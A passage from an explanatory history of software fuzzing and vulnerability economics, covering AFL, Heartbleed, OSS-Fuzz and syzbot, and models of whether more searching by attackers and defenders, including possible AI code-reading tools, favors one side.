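The advantage disappears if the parser compares all four bytes at once, as a single number. FAAA then takes the same branch as AAAA, so the fuzzer has no reason to keep it. Microsoft's SAGE could solve such a condition directly, but according to AFL's documentation, methods of that kind tend to be slow and unreliable in practice. Users can partly work around the problem by giving AFL a dictionary of likely words, but AFL can still fail on complicated formats. Google engineers once tried it on a Linux kernel flaw that served as a practice problem for a contest, and it did not find the flaw in hours of fuzzing unless they supplied seeds close to the answer.

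On real programs, AFL's gain over blind fuzzing depends on the seeds, the sample files that fuzzing starts from. One test in the whitepaper used patch, a Unix tool that applies a list of changes to a file. The seed was a dummy text file that reached 156 blocks of code. Blind fuzzing raised this to 228 and AFL to 1,765, because AFL built a patch file with four sections from scratch. The difference was much smaller in a second test, which began with a valid patch file and left out all random changes. There the seed reached 624 blocks, blind fuzzing 1,101 and AFL 1,452. AFL therefore helped most when the user had no good sample files. This made a collection like Google's 20 terabytes less important, which helped small teams, including small teams of attackers.

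### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that a large share of websites use to encrypt their connections. A flaw in OpenSSL, known as Heartbleed, became public in April 2014, within months of AFL's release.

The flaw was in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still there. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The programmer admitted to The Register (2014) that he forgot to check the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send a very short message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That could include passwords and the server's private keys, and the attack left no trace on the server.

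The Heartbleed bug entered OpenSSL's code on 31 December 2011 and shipped in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. It went unnoticed for two years, until two parties found it within two weeks of each other. *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) dates the first discovery, by Neel Mehta of Google's security team, to around 21 March 2014. Mehta told the podcast Risky Business that he had been going through the code line by line.

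Codenomicon, a Finnish company that grew out of the PROTOS work at Oulu, found the flaw by fuzzing at the start of April. Its fuzzer was programmed with the rules of the encryption protocol, and the company was testing a new feature that checked for unsafe behavior as well as crashes. Ilkka Sovanto of Finland's cyber security center, which handled Codenomicon's report, thinks the bug collision was no great coincidence. Sovanto (2014) points out in *Heartbleed* that other flaws in encryption software had come to light shortly before and drawn researchers to the same kind of code. Mehta also gave those earlier flaws as the reason for examining the code.

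The collision also hurried the disclosure. The OpenSSL team already suspected that somebody had leaked Mehta's discovery when the Finnish report arrived on 7 April, and it published the flaw that evening. Codenomicon and the Finnish center had been running decoy servers since 4 April to watch for attacks, and the first probes arrived about two hours after publication.

There is little sign that attackers knew of Heartbleed before it was disclosed on 7 April 2014. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, notes that four large collections of recorded network traffic contained no Heartbleed attacks from before that date, although a few targeted attacks could have gone unnoticed. After the disclosure, attackers used the flaw to break into an American hospital company and reach the data of about 4.5 million patients. As with the browser flaws of 2004 and 2006, the known harm came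 after defenders had found and published the flaw.

One reason nobody found Heartbleed sooner was that hardly anyone was reviewing OpenSSL's code. Thousands of large companies used the software without paying for it, and Schneier writes that none took the time to review it. The Irish Times' *Heartbleed exposes the vulnerability of internet* reports that the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Wheeler writes that it also had income from contracts and sometimes turned down money, so a lack of funds doesn't fully explain why the bug was missed.

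The other reason was technical. Heartbleed made the server read too much memory, which seldom causes a crash, so an ordinary fuzzer could have triggered the flaw many times without detecting it. Most commercial programs that scan source code for mistakes would also have missed it, because OpenSSL's code was so tangled.

A year later the journalist Hanno Böck tested whether AFL could have found Heartbleed (Boeck 2015, *How Heartbleed could've been found*). AFL could only feed files to a program, not network traffic, so he wrote a small program that connected two copies of OpenSSL to each other and saved their opening messages as files. AFL then altered the first message. With AddressSanitizer switched on, it found Heartbleed in about six hours on one machine. LLVM (2015) reports that libFuzzer, a new coverage-guided fuzzer that calls a library's functions directly instead of starting a program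 for each test, found the bug in less than a minute.

In a mailing-list post on the day Böck published, Zalewski said of AFL, his own tool, that it is much easier to find a flaw when you know it exists. He asked whether anyone would have thought to run AFL this way on this code beforehand and, if so, why nobody had. Böck had tried not to use what he knew about the flaw, but he conceded that AFL in early 2014 was little known, awkward to use and hard to combine with AddressSanitizer.

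Codenomicon's discovery is better evidence because the company did not know what it would find. It shows that fuzzing could catch Heartbleed in 2014 if someone had built a fuzzer for the protocol and a way to detect bad reads. Few volunteers had time to do that for their own project, and an outside company had no particular reason to do it for them.

### OSS-Fuzz

After Heartbleed, several technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year to support open-source software that the internet depends on. The Core Infrastructure Initiative, which distributed this money, also worked with Google on a service that would fuzz such software at Google's expense. Google launched a test version of the service, OSS-Fuzz, on 1 December 2016 (*Announcing OSS-Fuzz*, 2016). It accepted projects that had many users or were critical to the internet.

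A project joins by supplying instructions for building its code and one or more harnesses, which are short pieces of code that pass the fuzzer's bytes to a function in the project. Arya (2022) gives an example for a library that reads XML documents, in which the harness only passes the bytes to the library's reading function and frees the resulting document. An outside volunteer can write the harness if the developers have no time, and Google has more recently used language models for this as well.

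From there most of the process is automatic. According to Google's *Architecture*, OSS-Fuzz builds the project, and ClusterFuzz downloads the build and starts fuzzing it. Each time the developers change their code, ClusterFuzz switches to the new version. OSS-Fuzz began with libFuzzer and AddressSanitizer and added other tools later.

When a program crashes, ClusterFuzz first checks whether the crash matches an earlier one, so that developers don't get hundreds of reports about one bug. Then it cuts the input down to the few bytes needed to cause the crash. To find the change that introduced the bug, it tries the input on older versions. If the newest version crashes and the one from 1,000 changes ago does not, ClusterFuzz tests the version halfway between and keeps halving the remaining range until it finds the change, which takes about ten tests.

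ClusterFuzz then files a report that only the project's developers and Google can see. This starts a 90-day deadline, after which Google makes the report public whether or not there is a fix. Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* allow up to 14 more days if the developers have already scheduled a patch. After the developers change the code, ClusterFuzz runs the crashing input again and closes the report if the program no longer crashes.

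Fixed bugs become public sooner. According to one version of Google's documentation, the report opens as soon as ClusterFuzz has verified the fix, while another version says it opens 30 days later. The delay matters because the report includes an input that triggers the bug, and many users will still be running the old code.

FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices, was one of the first projects to join OSS-Fuzz. A few hours after a change to FreeType's source code, OSS-Fuzz found that the new code read past the end of a block of memory. It notified the developer, the developer fixed the bug, and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix, all within a day. Heartbleed, a bug of the same general kind, had lasted more than two years.

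### What attackers could copy

Attackers could use nearly all of the same software. AFL, libFuzzer and AddressSanitizer were free from the start. Google open-sourced ClusterFuzz in February 2019, and the internet company Fastly has described using a copy of OSS-Fuzz to fuzz its private code continuously. A competent criminal group could do the same to open-source projects, using the harnesses that those projects had already published.

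Defenders' advantage in timing was harder for attackers to copy. Attackers can read and fuzz a change to an open-source program as soon as the developers can, but they can use a flaw they find only if it survives until a release reaches users. With Heartbleed, 74 days passed between the change that introduced the flaw and the release. A service that fuzzed the heartbeat code during that time could have found the flaw early enough for developers to fix it before anyone was exposed, while an attacker who found it would have had to wait and hope that nobody else did. This advantage doesn't extend to flaws already released, for which defenders still have to get a patch to users before an attacker exploits the flaw.

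Free computing helped defenders a lot because most projects could not pay for their own. People had already fuzzed the image-processing programs ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick a good deal with AFL, but OSS-Fuzz found more than 425 further security issues in them, according to *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* by Alex Gaynor, who worked on fuzzing both programs. Gaynor thinks one of the main reasons was the amount of computing OSS-Fuzz used, which he estimates at about 30 cores for each harness.

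An attacker interested in one program could easily match this, since 30 cores cost about $13,000 a year at the 5 cents per core-hour assumed earlier. Matching OSS-Fuzz on every project would cost far more, though an attacker may need only one good flaw in one widely used program. Attackers also have a reason to hide their discoveries from each other, so each group has to repeat the same search, whereas a flaw that OSS-Fuzz finds and developers fix is fixed for every user who installs the update. Still, given the 425 issues, anyone with a modest budget could probably have found many flaws in these programs before OSS-Fuzz did.

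Shrinking a crashing input helps anyone who wants to write an exploit. But finding the code change that introduced the bug and checking the fix mainly save developers' time and have little value to an attacker. In terms of the earlier example, these two steps raise δ, the share of flaws that defenders remove, and barely affect *a*, the share that attackers find.

ClusterFuzz automated everything except writing the harnesses and fixing the bugs, according to *ClusterFuzz Fuzzing At Google Scale* (Arya, 2019). Both manual steps leave openings for attackers. If developers don't fix a bug within the deadline, Google publishes it along with the input that triggers it. If no harness calls a function, OSS-Fuzz never tests that function properly, however many cores it has. An attacker can read the public harnesses, find a function they leave out, and write a harness for it.

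## 2004 to 2022: Models of who gains when both sides search harder

Services such as OSS-Fuzz make sense only if fixing flaws leaves attackers with noticeably fewer to find. Fixing 40 flaws clearly does so in a program that has 50, but it changes almost nothing in a program that has 50,000. From 2004 onward, researchers tried to work out which case is closer to real software, and what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at searching.

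### Does finding flaws use them up?

The security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted it. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004) considers someone who discovers a flaw that nobody is exploiting. Publishing it along with a patch leads to attacks on everyone who is slow to install the patch, at a cost *P*. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, at a cost *Q*, and then the flaw becomes public anyway. If *r* is the chance that an attacker finds it, publishing reduces the expected harm only when

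*r*(*Q* + *P*) > *P*.

If secret attacks would do as much harm as public ones, *r* has to be above one half for publishing to be worthwhile. In a program with an enormous number of flaws, *r* is close to zero, so publishing does more harm than good.

Rescorla could not count the remaining flaws, but if their number was shrinking, the number of new reports each month should decline too. He looked for this decline in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, for one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. His regressions showed no significant decline for any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they first shipped, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

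The full set of 1,391 usable flaws did show a decline. The fitted curve implies a half-life of about 2.8 years, although the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another. Rescorla thought even this estimate was too optimistic, because recent programs could not yet have any old flaws to report. A half-life of 2.8 years means that defenders remove about 2% of the stock each month, compared with 5% in the earlier illustration, before allowing for the time it takes to install patches.

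The method has a serious weakness, which Rescorla acknowledged. If twice as many people search for half as many flaws, the number of reports stays the same. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A steady flow of reports or fixes may therefore reflect staffing more than the number of flaws left.

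Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with better data on a single system, OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. They traced each vulnerability through the source code to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already present in the first version studied. Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a fitted model, they estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in that first version, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered.

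Better dates and a longer study period partly explain the different result. The decline in OpenBSD became statistically significant only at the end of the sixth year, whereas Rescorla had about three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat. OpenBSD's developers were also unusually careful, so their success doesn't show that other projects were running out of flaws. Ozment and Schechter could not measure search effort either, so waning interest might explain part of the decline.

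Later evidence mostly supports them. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. OpenBSD and Firefox both became less vulnerable with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Finding flaws therefore seems to use them up in well-run projects, but slowly. Half of the old OpenBSD flaws reported had survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had predicted a faster decline, but Ozment later told readers to use the slower estimate.

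### How often two parties find the same flaw

Bug collisions, in which attackers and defenders find the same flaw, are a more direct test. They will be common if there are few flaws and rare if there are very many.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, drew on rare access to one group's private stockpile. It covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and the flaws they used. In a typical stockpile, other people found and published about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the figure at less than 1% for the first 90 days and 40% over the life of the collection. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted about 18 months or less.

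All of this comes from one group, which chose to share its data. The journalist Hanno Böck accepted the seven-year lifetime for these particular flaws but objected that the 5.7% rested on a dubious assumption. He also pointed out that other companies might have withheld data that supported an unwelcome conclusion. The 5.7% also omits flaws that a second attacker found and kept secret.

Herr, Schneier and Morris instead counted duplicate reports to software makers. In July 2017 they estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities had at least two independent discoverers within a year (abstract posted in Schneier 2017, *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*). Within days, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier 2017) acknowledged two mistakes. Many of the "duplicates" in Chrome's records were automatic reports from ClusterFuzz or repeat reports by the same person. The corrected paper,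 *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris 2017), covers about 2,600 vulnerabilities and lowers the estimate to 12.7%.

This figure may understate how easy the flaws were to find again. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure. After developers fix a flaw, people have little reason to report it again, so the count misses those who would have found it later. But the figure may also overstate how often attackers would find the same flaws, because people who report to the same company may use similar tools and look in similar places, while secretive attackers may search quite differently.

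HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* (2015) takes a third approach, modeling the market in which attackers and defenders both buy vulnerabilities. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting flaws, built the model with researchers from MIT and Harvard. The model put the overlap between attackers' and defenders' discoveries at 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software, where people had already found the obvious flaws.

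| Source | What it covers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that credit more than one discoverer | just under 8% |
| HackerOne | Model of young software | 9% |
| HackerOne | Model of mature software | 0.8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | One group's secret flaws that others published within a year | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Duplicate reports for Chrome | 10.8% |
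| Herr and colleagues | Duplicate reports for Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Duplicate reports for Android | 21.9% |

Extra defensive searching helps less when defenders find few of the flaws that attackers hold. Suppose attackers hold 100 flaws in mature software and defenders find 0.8% of them, leaving the attackers with about 99. If defenders double their search and this overlap doubles to 1.6%, the attackers still keep about 98. But if the overlap started at 45%, doubling it to 90% would cut the attackers' holdings from 55 to 10.

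HackerOne concluded that paying more people to search works well for young software, but that better tools shrink attackers' stockpiles of flaws faster. The second conclusion depends on whether the tools find the same flaws that attackers do. HackerOne also reports that many people who sell flaws to governments say they rarely use tools to find them. A fuzzer run by defenders could therefore find many flaws but barely reduce attackers' stockpiles.

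### Doubling both sides' effort

Garfinkel and Dafoe turned this dependence on overlap into a general result. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, and each side's finds are a random selection. The chance that defenders have missed any particular flaw is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. Attackers can therefore expect

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days, which here means flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not. The formula holds until one side has found all *N* flaws.

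Suppose a program has 10 flaws. If each side finds two, there is an 80% chance that defenders missed any given flaw, so attackers expect to have 1.6 zero-days. If each side finds five, attackers expect 2.5, because they find more flaws and defenders still miss half of them. If each side finds eight, the expected number falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, attackers have none.

The last column of the table shows the other measure of the balance, which is how much effort attackers need, compared with defenders, to expect one zero-day.

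| Flaws each side finds | Chance defenders missed a given flaw | Attackers' zero-days | Attackers' effort needed for one zero-day, as a share of defenders' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 111% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 63% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 40% |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 63% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 111% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | impossible |

Attackers do best by both measures when each side finds half of the flaws. Extra effort on both sides helps attackers up to that point, then helps defenders because the number of flaws is finite. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast this with missiles fired at a ship, where defenders probably cannot launch enough interceptors to fill the airspace, so more missiles on both sides would keep favoring the attacker.

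The calculation assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each side finds one more flaw per unit of effort until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that moderate changes to these assumptions leave the basic pattern in place but change who gains and when.

Defenders benefit when both sides tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, both sides find the easiest flaws first, and attackers who make no more effort than defenders never get a zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might push in this direction, since two copies of a tool are likely to overlap more in what they find than two people are. They therefore called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

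Diminishing returns favor attackers, or at least delay the defenders' gain. If each side searches at random and often finds the same flaws again, attackers still do best when each side has found half of the flaws. But with 10 flaws, attackers still expect 2.3 zero-days when each side makes enough effort to have found all ten under the original assumption, and 1.2 when each side doubles that effort.

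The overlap estimates give a rough idea of where real software stood in 2017. In this model, the share of attackers' flaws that defenders also find is *D*/*N*. An overlap of 12.7% is well below one half, so more searching by both sides would have helped attackers. Both sides would have had to increase their effort about sevenfold before attackers were back where they started. With RAND's 5.7%, the increase would be about 17-fold, and with 0.8%, about 124-fold. With the diminishing returns just described, the sevenfold and 17-fold increases become about 15-fold and 49-fold. All these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the overlap estimates come from different kinds of data and none measures *D*/*N* exactly.

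### From more effort to later years

OD-scaling describes what happens as effort increases, not as time passes. If both sides keep searching at a constant rate of effort, the model does not imply that attackers will gain this year and defenders the next.

Garfinkel and Dafoe measure effort by how many flaws it can find, so a tool that makes each hour of searching ten times as productive counts as a tenfold increase in effort, even if nobody spends more. If tools keep improving and both sides get them at about the same time, attackers gain in the early years and defenders gain later. But if improvement stops before defenders can find half of the flaws, attackers keep their gain.

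In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers gain first even if both sides start using a tool on the same day, because each side finds flaws that the other misses. With fuzzing, the early advantage came from defenders adopting the tool late. Giving defenders a head start would help in both cases, but persuading them to adopt tools promptly would solve only the problem of late adoption.

Defenders also eventually win in this model only because nobody adds new flaws. In the earlier illustration, where developers kept adding them, attackers' finds fell back to their old level, not to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this point and expect a decisive long-run advantage for defenders only if tools can find a large majority of flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

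### The cost of one more flaw

There is good evidence on how quickly returns from fuzzing diminish. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested almost 300 open-source programs with libFuzzer and AFL, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated extra machines by dividing the time each discovery took, so a flaw that took one machine eight minutes counted as taking eight machines one minute. This assumes that the machines share their work perfectly, so getting the same results in practice would take more machines.

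Researchers found that with twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time. But each further increase in the number of flaws found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again. In one test on 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, using 32 times as many machines found only about four more of the vulnerabilities.

This happens because some flaws are much harder to trigger than others. If one input in a thousand triggers the easiest flaw, one in ten thousand the next, one in a hundred thousand the third, and so on, a million inputs will probably find the first four. Finding a fifth takes about ten million inputs, and a sixth about a hundred million. A hundred times as many machines would find the first four flaws a hundred times as fast, but would find only two more in the original time.

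In a larger example, Böhme and Falk suppose that Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it has found nothing new for a month. It then uses 2.5 million machines for another month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. To find another five in a month with the same fuzzer, an attacker would need 250 million machines, a hundred times as many as Google used. At the 5 cents per core-hour assumed earlier, with one core per machine, that would cost $9 billion.

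An attacker with only 5 million machines, twice Google's number, would find far fewer flaws. Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding even one new critical flaw at about 15% or less. That seems too low, because if each hundredfold increase in machines finds five flaws, each doubling should find about 0.75 on average. Even so, an attacker would have to spend a great deal to match or double Google's effort, and would find less than one new flaw on average.

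A hundredfold increase is much more useful against flaws that the attacker's existing machines could find. A search that would take a month then takes about seven hours. This could matter a great deal when developers have just released new code, or when defenders have found a flaw but users haven't installed the patch. If nobody has fuzzed a program, a few machines are enough to find the easy flaws, as they were for Charlie Miller in 2010.

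By this law, heavy fuzzing by defenders protects software only against people who use the same method. In the tiny parser described earlier, replacing a blind fuzzer with a guided one helped as much as using a million times as many machines. A new tool can therefore quickly find many bugs in software where older tools had nearly stopped finding them.

### Searchers that read code

There is little reason to expect flaws to be as hard to find by reading code as by fuzzing. A flaw that only one input in four billion triggers is hard to find with a fuzzer, but a person may see it at a glance. Other flaws turn up quickly in random testing even though their cause is hard to spot in the code. A person reading code will also eventually stop noticing new things, but the returns from reading need not diminish at the same rate as those from fuzzing.

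Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, provide a way to compare searchers. They write the rate of discovery after *t* weeks as

*R* = *C* × *t*^(−α).

Here *C* is roughly the number of flaws found per week at the start, and α measures how quickly that rate falls. If α is above 1, the total number of flaws found approaches a limit. If α is 1, each doubling of search time adds the same number of flaws, which matches Böhme and Falk's law. If α is below 1, the total grows faster than that, without limit.

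Earlier experiments gave an α between 2 and 4 for simple black-box fuzzers and about 0.4 for bug bounty hunters. At 0.4, searching for a hundred times as long yields about 16 times as many flaws, whereas a simple fuzzer would find almost nothing more. The OpenBSD reports look closer to Böhme and Falk's law. Of the seven models that Ozment and Schechter tried, only the logarithmic one fit well enough. At least some of those reports presumably came from people reading code.

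A crowd also has an advantage over a single reader because new people keep joining, each with different habits and knowledge. An AI system that reads code might behave like a varied crowd or like one person rereading the same files. Neither the fuzzing law nor the human data alone is enough to tell which.

Lohn and Jackson compared a fuzzer and a crowd of people with two imaginary AI systems. One searches ten times as fast as people. The other starts at the same speed as people but is more creative, with an α only a tenth as large. The table gives the number of flaws their formula predicts each would find in one program after the first week. In these calculations, "ten times as fast" means a *C* ten times as large, and the fuzzer's α is 3, the value that fits Lohn and Jackson's estimate of its *C*.

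| Searcher | *C* | α | Found by the end of year 1 | Found by the end of year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 85.5 | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| People | 6 | 0.4 | 97 | 416 |
| Faster AI | 60 | 0.4 | 970 | 4,162 |
| More creative AI | 6 | 0.04 | 271 | 2,524 |

Lohn and Jackson stress that the more creative system must eventually find more flaws than the faster one. With these numbers, that takes about 40 years. But a searcher working ten times as fast would also reach the harder flaws ten times sooner, and if the calculation allows for that, the more creative system catches up in about three years. Either way, the model has no limit on the number of flaws in a program, which becomes harder to believe as the totals reach the thousands.

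If developers test a program for four weeks before release, the simple fuzzer leaves fewer than three flaws that anyone could later find with the same tool. The more creative AI leaves about 250 that it could find in the rest of the first year alone. Lohn and Jackson therefore expect defenders to benefit from fast tools that soon stop finding new flaws, because they can use them before release. Creative tools, with an α below 1, may help attackers more, because they keep finding flaws in software that people already use.

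That conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic, because the model counts the flaws a searcher finds without distinguishing attackers from defenders. A creative tool would also help defenders if they ran it more than attackers did and fixed what it found. For attackers to gain more, the two sides must also find mostly different flaws, or defenders must be unable to keep up with repairs.

### Exploits against patches

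In all the search models above, a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it. Lohn and Jackson's patching model covers what happens afterward. It multiplies the share of machines that still lack the patch by the chance that somebody has written an exploit. Both numbers come from studies of past vulnerabilities. Developers had a patch ready before disclosure for 78% of flaws and usually finished the others fairly soon. Installation was much slower, and half of the machines were still unpatched after about 100 days.

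For flaws that became public before there was a patch, the share of machines open to attack peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Writing patches instantly would reduce that share only a little, because installation causes most of the delay. If exploits were written instantly, the share would rise greatly, because every unpatched machine would be open to attack from the first day. Lohn and Jackson therefore conclude that automatic exploit writing helps attackers more than automatic patch writing helps defenders.

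Faster installation could more than make up for this after the first few weeks. The next table uses their formulas for a flaw that has a patch on the day it becomes public.

| Change | Highest share of machines open to attack | Share after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36%, on day 45 | 31% |
| Instant exploits | 100%, on day 0 | 50% |
| Installation five times as fast | 21%, on day 10 | 2% |
| Both | 100%, on day 0 | 3% |

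Even with both changes, attackers gain in the first days, when a worm or a well-prepared criminal group can do a lot of damage. The model also assumes that attackers can use an exploit everywhere as soon as it exists, which exaggerates the danger for most flaws. But the ranking of the delays seems sound. Unless installation gets faster, tools that speed up both exploits and patches will probably favor attackers, no matter how good defenders get at finding flaws.

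### What to measure

The models differ on several measurable points, including how much the two sides' finds overlap. Rescorla's argument depends on the overlap staying close to zero. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, it rises as both sides search harder, and defenders start to gain once it passes one half. The best test would be to check how many of the flaws attackers are found to have used were already on defenders' lists. Comparing what people, fuzzers and AI systems find in the same program would also help.

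The models also differ on how many new flaws each extra unit of effort finds in code that hasn't changed. Böhme and Falk expect every doubling of effort to add about the same number. Lohn and Jackson's creative searcher would nearly double its total each time. Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model also predicts doubling, but only until the flaws run out. Telling these predictions apart requires a record of the hours or computing power spent, which the ICAT and OpenBSD studies lacked.

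The age of newly found flaws would show whether defenders are using up the old stock. If they are, and they keep searching old code as hard as before, fewer of the flaws they find should be years old. The number of flaws per million lines of new code also matters because it sets the level at which the stock can settle. A third measure is the time from a flaw's publication to the first exploit, compared with the time until most users install the patch. If the first falls from weeks to hours while the second stays at 100 days, attackers could gain even as the stock of undiscovered flaws shrinks.

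## 2017 to 2025: What continuous fuzzing changed and what it left

Google launched OSS-Fuzz to catch flaws soon after programmers introduced them. Five months later, in May 2017, Google reported 47 participating projects, more than 1,000 bugs and 264 potential vulnerabilities (*OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). To attract more projects, it offered $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for a thorough setup. By May 2025, according to the *OSS-Fuzz* project page, the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. The project count is rounded down. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of projects fuzzed by that January at 1,288.

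Totals like these can only rise, so they don't show whether the software became safer. More useful measures are how long bugs lasted within each project and whether OSS-Fuzz kept finding as many.

### New mistakes and old ones

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs reported in 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020. The median bug was 5 days old when OSS-Fuzz reported it, and the median fix came 5.3 days after the report. Developers met Google's 90-day deadline for nine in ten of the bugs they fixed.

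Developers had left 22% of the bugs unfixed. About half of these were crashes that OSS-Fuzz could not reproduce reliably, which left developers with little information for fixing them. The other 2,464 were reproducible, and anyone could read the reports once the deadline had passed. Many of these were hangs or excessive memory use, which an attacker might use to stop a program but not to take it over.

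The same was true of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found in general. For just over half of them, the main risk was that a program would crash or hang. Another 14% could expose the contents of memory, as Heartbleed did, and 2% let a program write past the end of a block of memory, which can give an attacker full control. The number of flaws that a serious attacker would want is therefore much smaller than the totals.

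Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, got a very different figure for how long bugs lasted. They traced about 8,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs to the source code change that had probably caused each one. The median time from that change to the fix was 324 days.

The two studies date bugs differently. Ding and Le Goues used the date of the first version that ClusterFuzz could crash, which is too recent if the faulty code is older than the harness that reaches it. Keller and colleagues found that 47% of the bugs they traced were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report. The 5-day figure is best read as the time OSS-Fuzz took to find new mistakes in code it already tested, while the 324-day figure also covers old flaws in code that nobody had fuzzed properly before.

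Whether the number of bugs found fell over time also depends on this distinction. Keller and colleagues found a downward trend in 532 of 562 projects, or 95%. In systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux systems, OSS-Fuzz found 58 bugs in 2018, 45 in 2019 and 21 in 2020. But when the researchers left out bugs older than the project's use of fuzzing, the number found fell in only 278 of 536 projects, or 52%, about what chance would produce if there were no trend.

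Shirai and colleagues saw the same pattern in about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. OSS-Fuzz found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session and in 20% in the second. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session, then stayed near 2.2% for thousands more, declining only slightly. Nearly all projects ran one session a day, so OSS-Fuzz still found bugs in an average project on about eight days a year.

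Ding and Le Goues describe long quiet periods in the larger projects, broken by bursts of new bugs, rather than a smooth decline. ClusterFuzz probably exaggerates the bursts, because it gives more computing power to harnesses that are still reaching new code.

The record looks like the earlier illustration, with a rush of finds from the old stock of flaws followed by a steady flow that depends on how many mistakes developers add. Developers do not seem to have made fewer mistakes, but many of the projects were growing, so a constant number of finds may mean slightly fewer mistakes per line of code.

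Finding those mistakes quickly still made a large difference. Suppose a project adds eight bugs a year and each lasts about 10 days. Users of the newest code would be exposed to one of these bugs about a fifth of the time. If each lasted 438 days, the median lifespan that Li and Paxson found for vulnerabilities in 2017, the project would contain nearly ten at any moment. This calculation treats medians as averages, and the slowest fixes would raise the first figure, but not enough to close the gap. Quick fixes would also remove many of the bugs before a release.

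Users were already running software with the older flaws, so a fix in the source code didn't protect them until they updated. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of the bugs to entries in CVE, the public list of vulnerabilities that many security tools rely on. A company that used the list to decide what to update would have missed most of the fixes for security flaws that OSS-Fuzz found.

### The Linux kernel's backlog

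The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, got its own continuous fuzzing service in 2017. Google's syzbot keeps building new versions of the kernel and tests them with syzkaller, a coverage-guided fuzzer that sends them strange sequences of requests. Syzbot emails bug reports to the kernel developers' public mailing lists.

The table combines figures from Vyukov (2019), *syzbot update and open problems*, and Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2024), *Syzbot BoF (LPC'24)*. All work or worked on syzbot at Google.

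| Period | Bugs reported | Bugs fixed | Open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two years, to 2019 | 2,281 | 1,523 | 758 |
| January to August 2023 | 944 | 479 | – |
| January to August 2024 | 1,479 | 530 | 1,226 |

In the first two years, developers fixed two bugs for every three that syzbot reported, but in 2024 they fixed only about one for every three. Reports had risen by 57% in a year, and fixes by only 11%. The list of open bugs would be much longer if syzbot did not also close some old reports automatically.

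Developers dealt with more of syzbot's reports when those reports included more information about the crash. Nogikh (2023), in *Syzbot*, found that within 45 days they dealt with 39% of reports that included both a program that reproduced the crash and the change that seemed to have caused it, 19% of those with only the program, and 14% of those with neither. Better reports would therefore help, but developers left most of the best ones for longer than 45 days.

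Many kernel developers also doubt that the bugs deserve their time. In July 2026 Theodore Ts'o, who maintains one of the kernel's main file systems, wrote that "not all bugs are worth fixing" and called the work an unfunded mandate. He argued that companies should pay for the work if they want every bug fixed. The syzbot bugs he saw mostly required administrator rights or a deliberately corrupted disk image, so an attacker would gain little from them. If his experience is typical, the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests.

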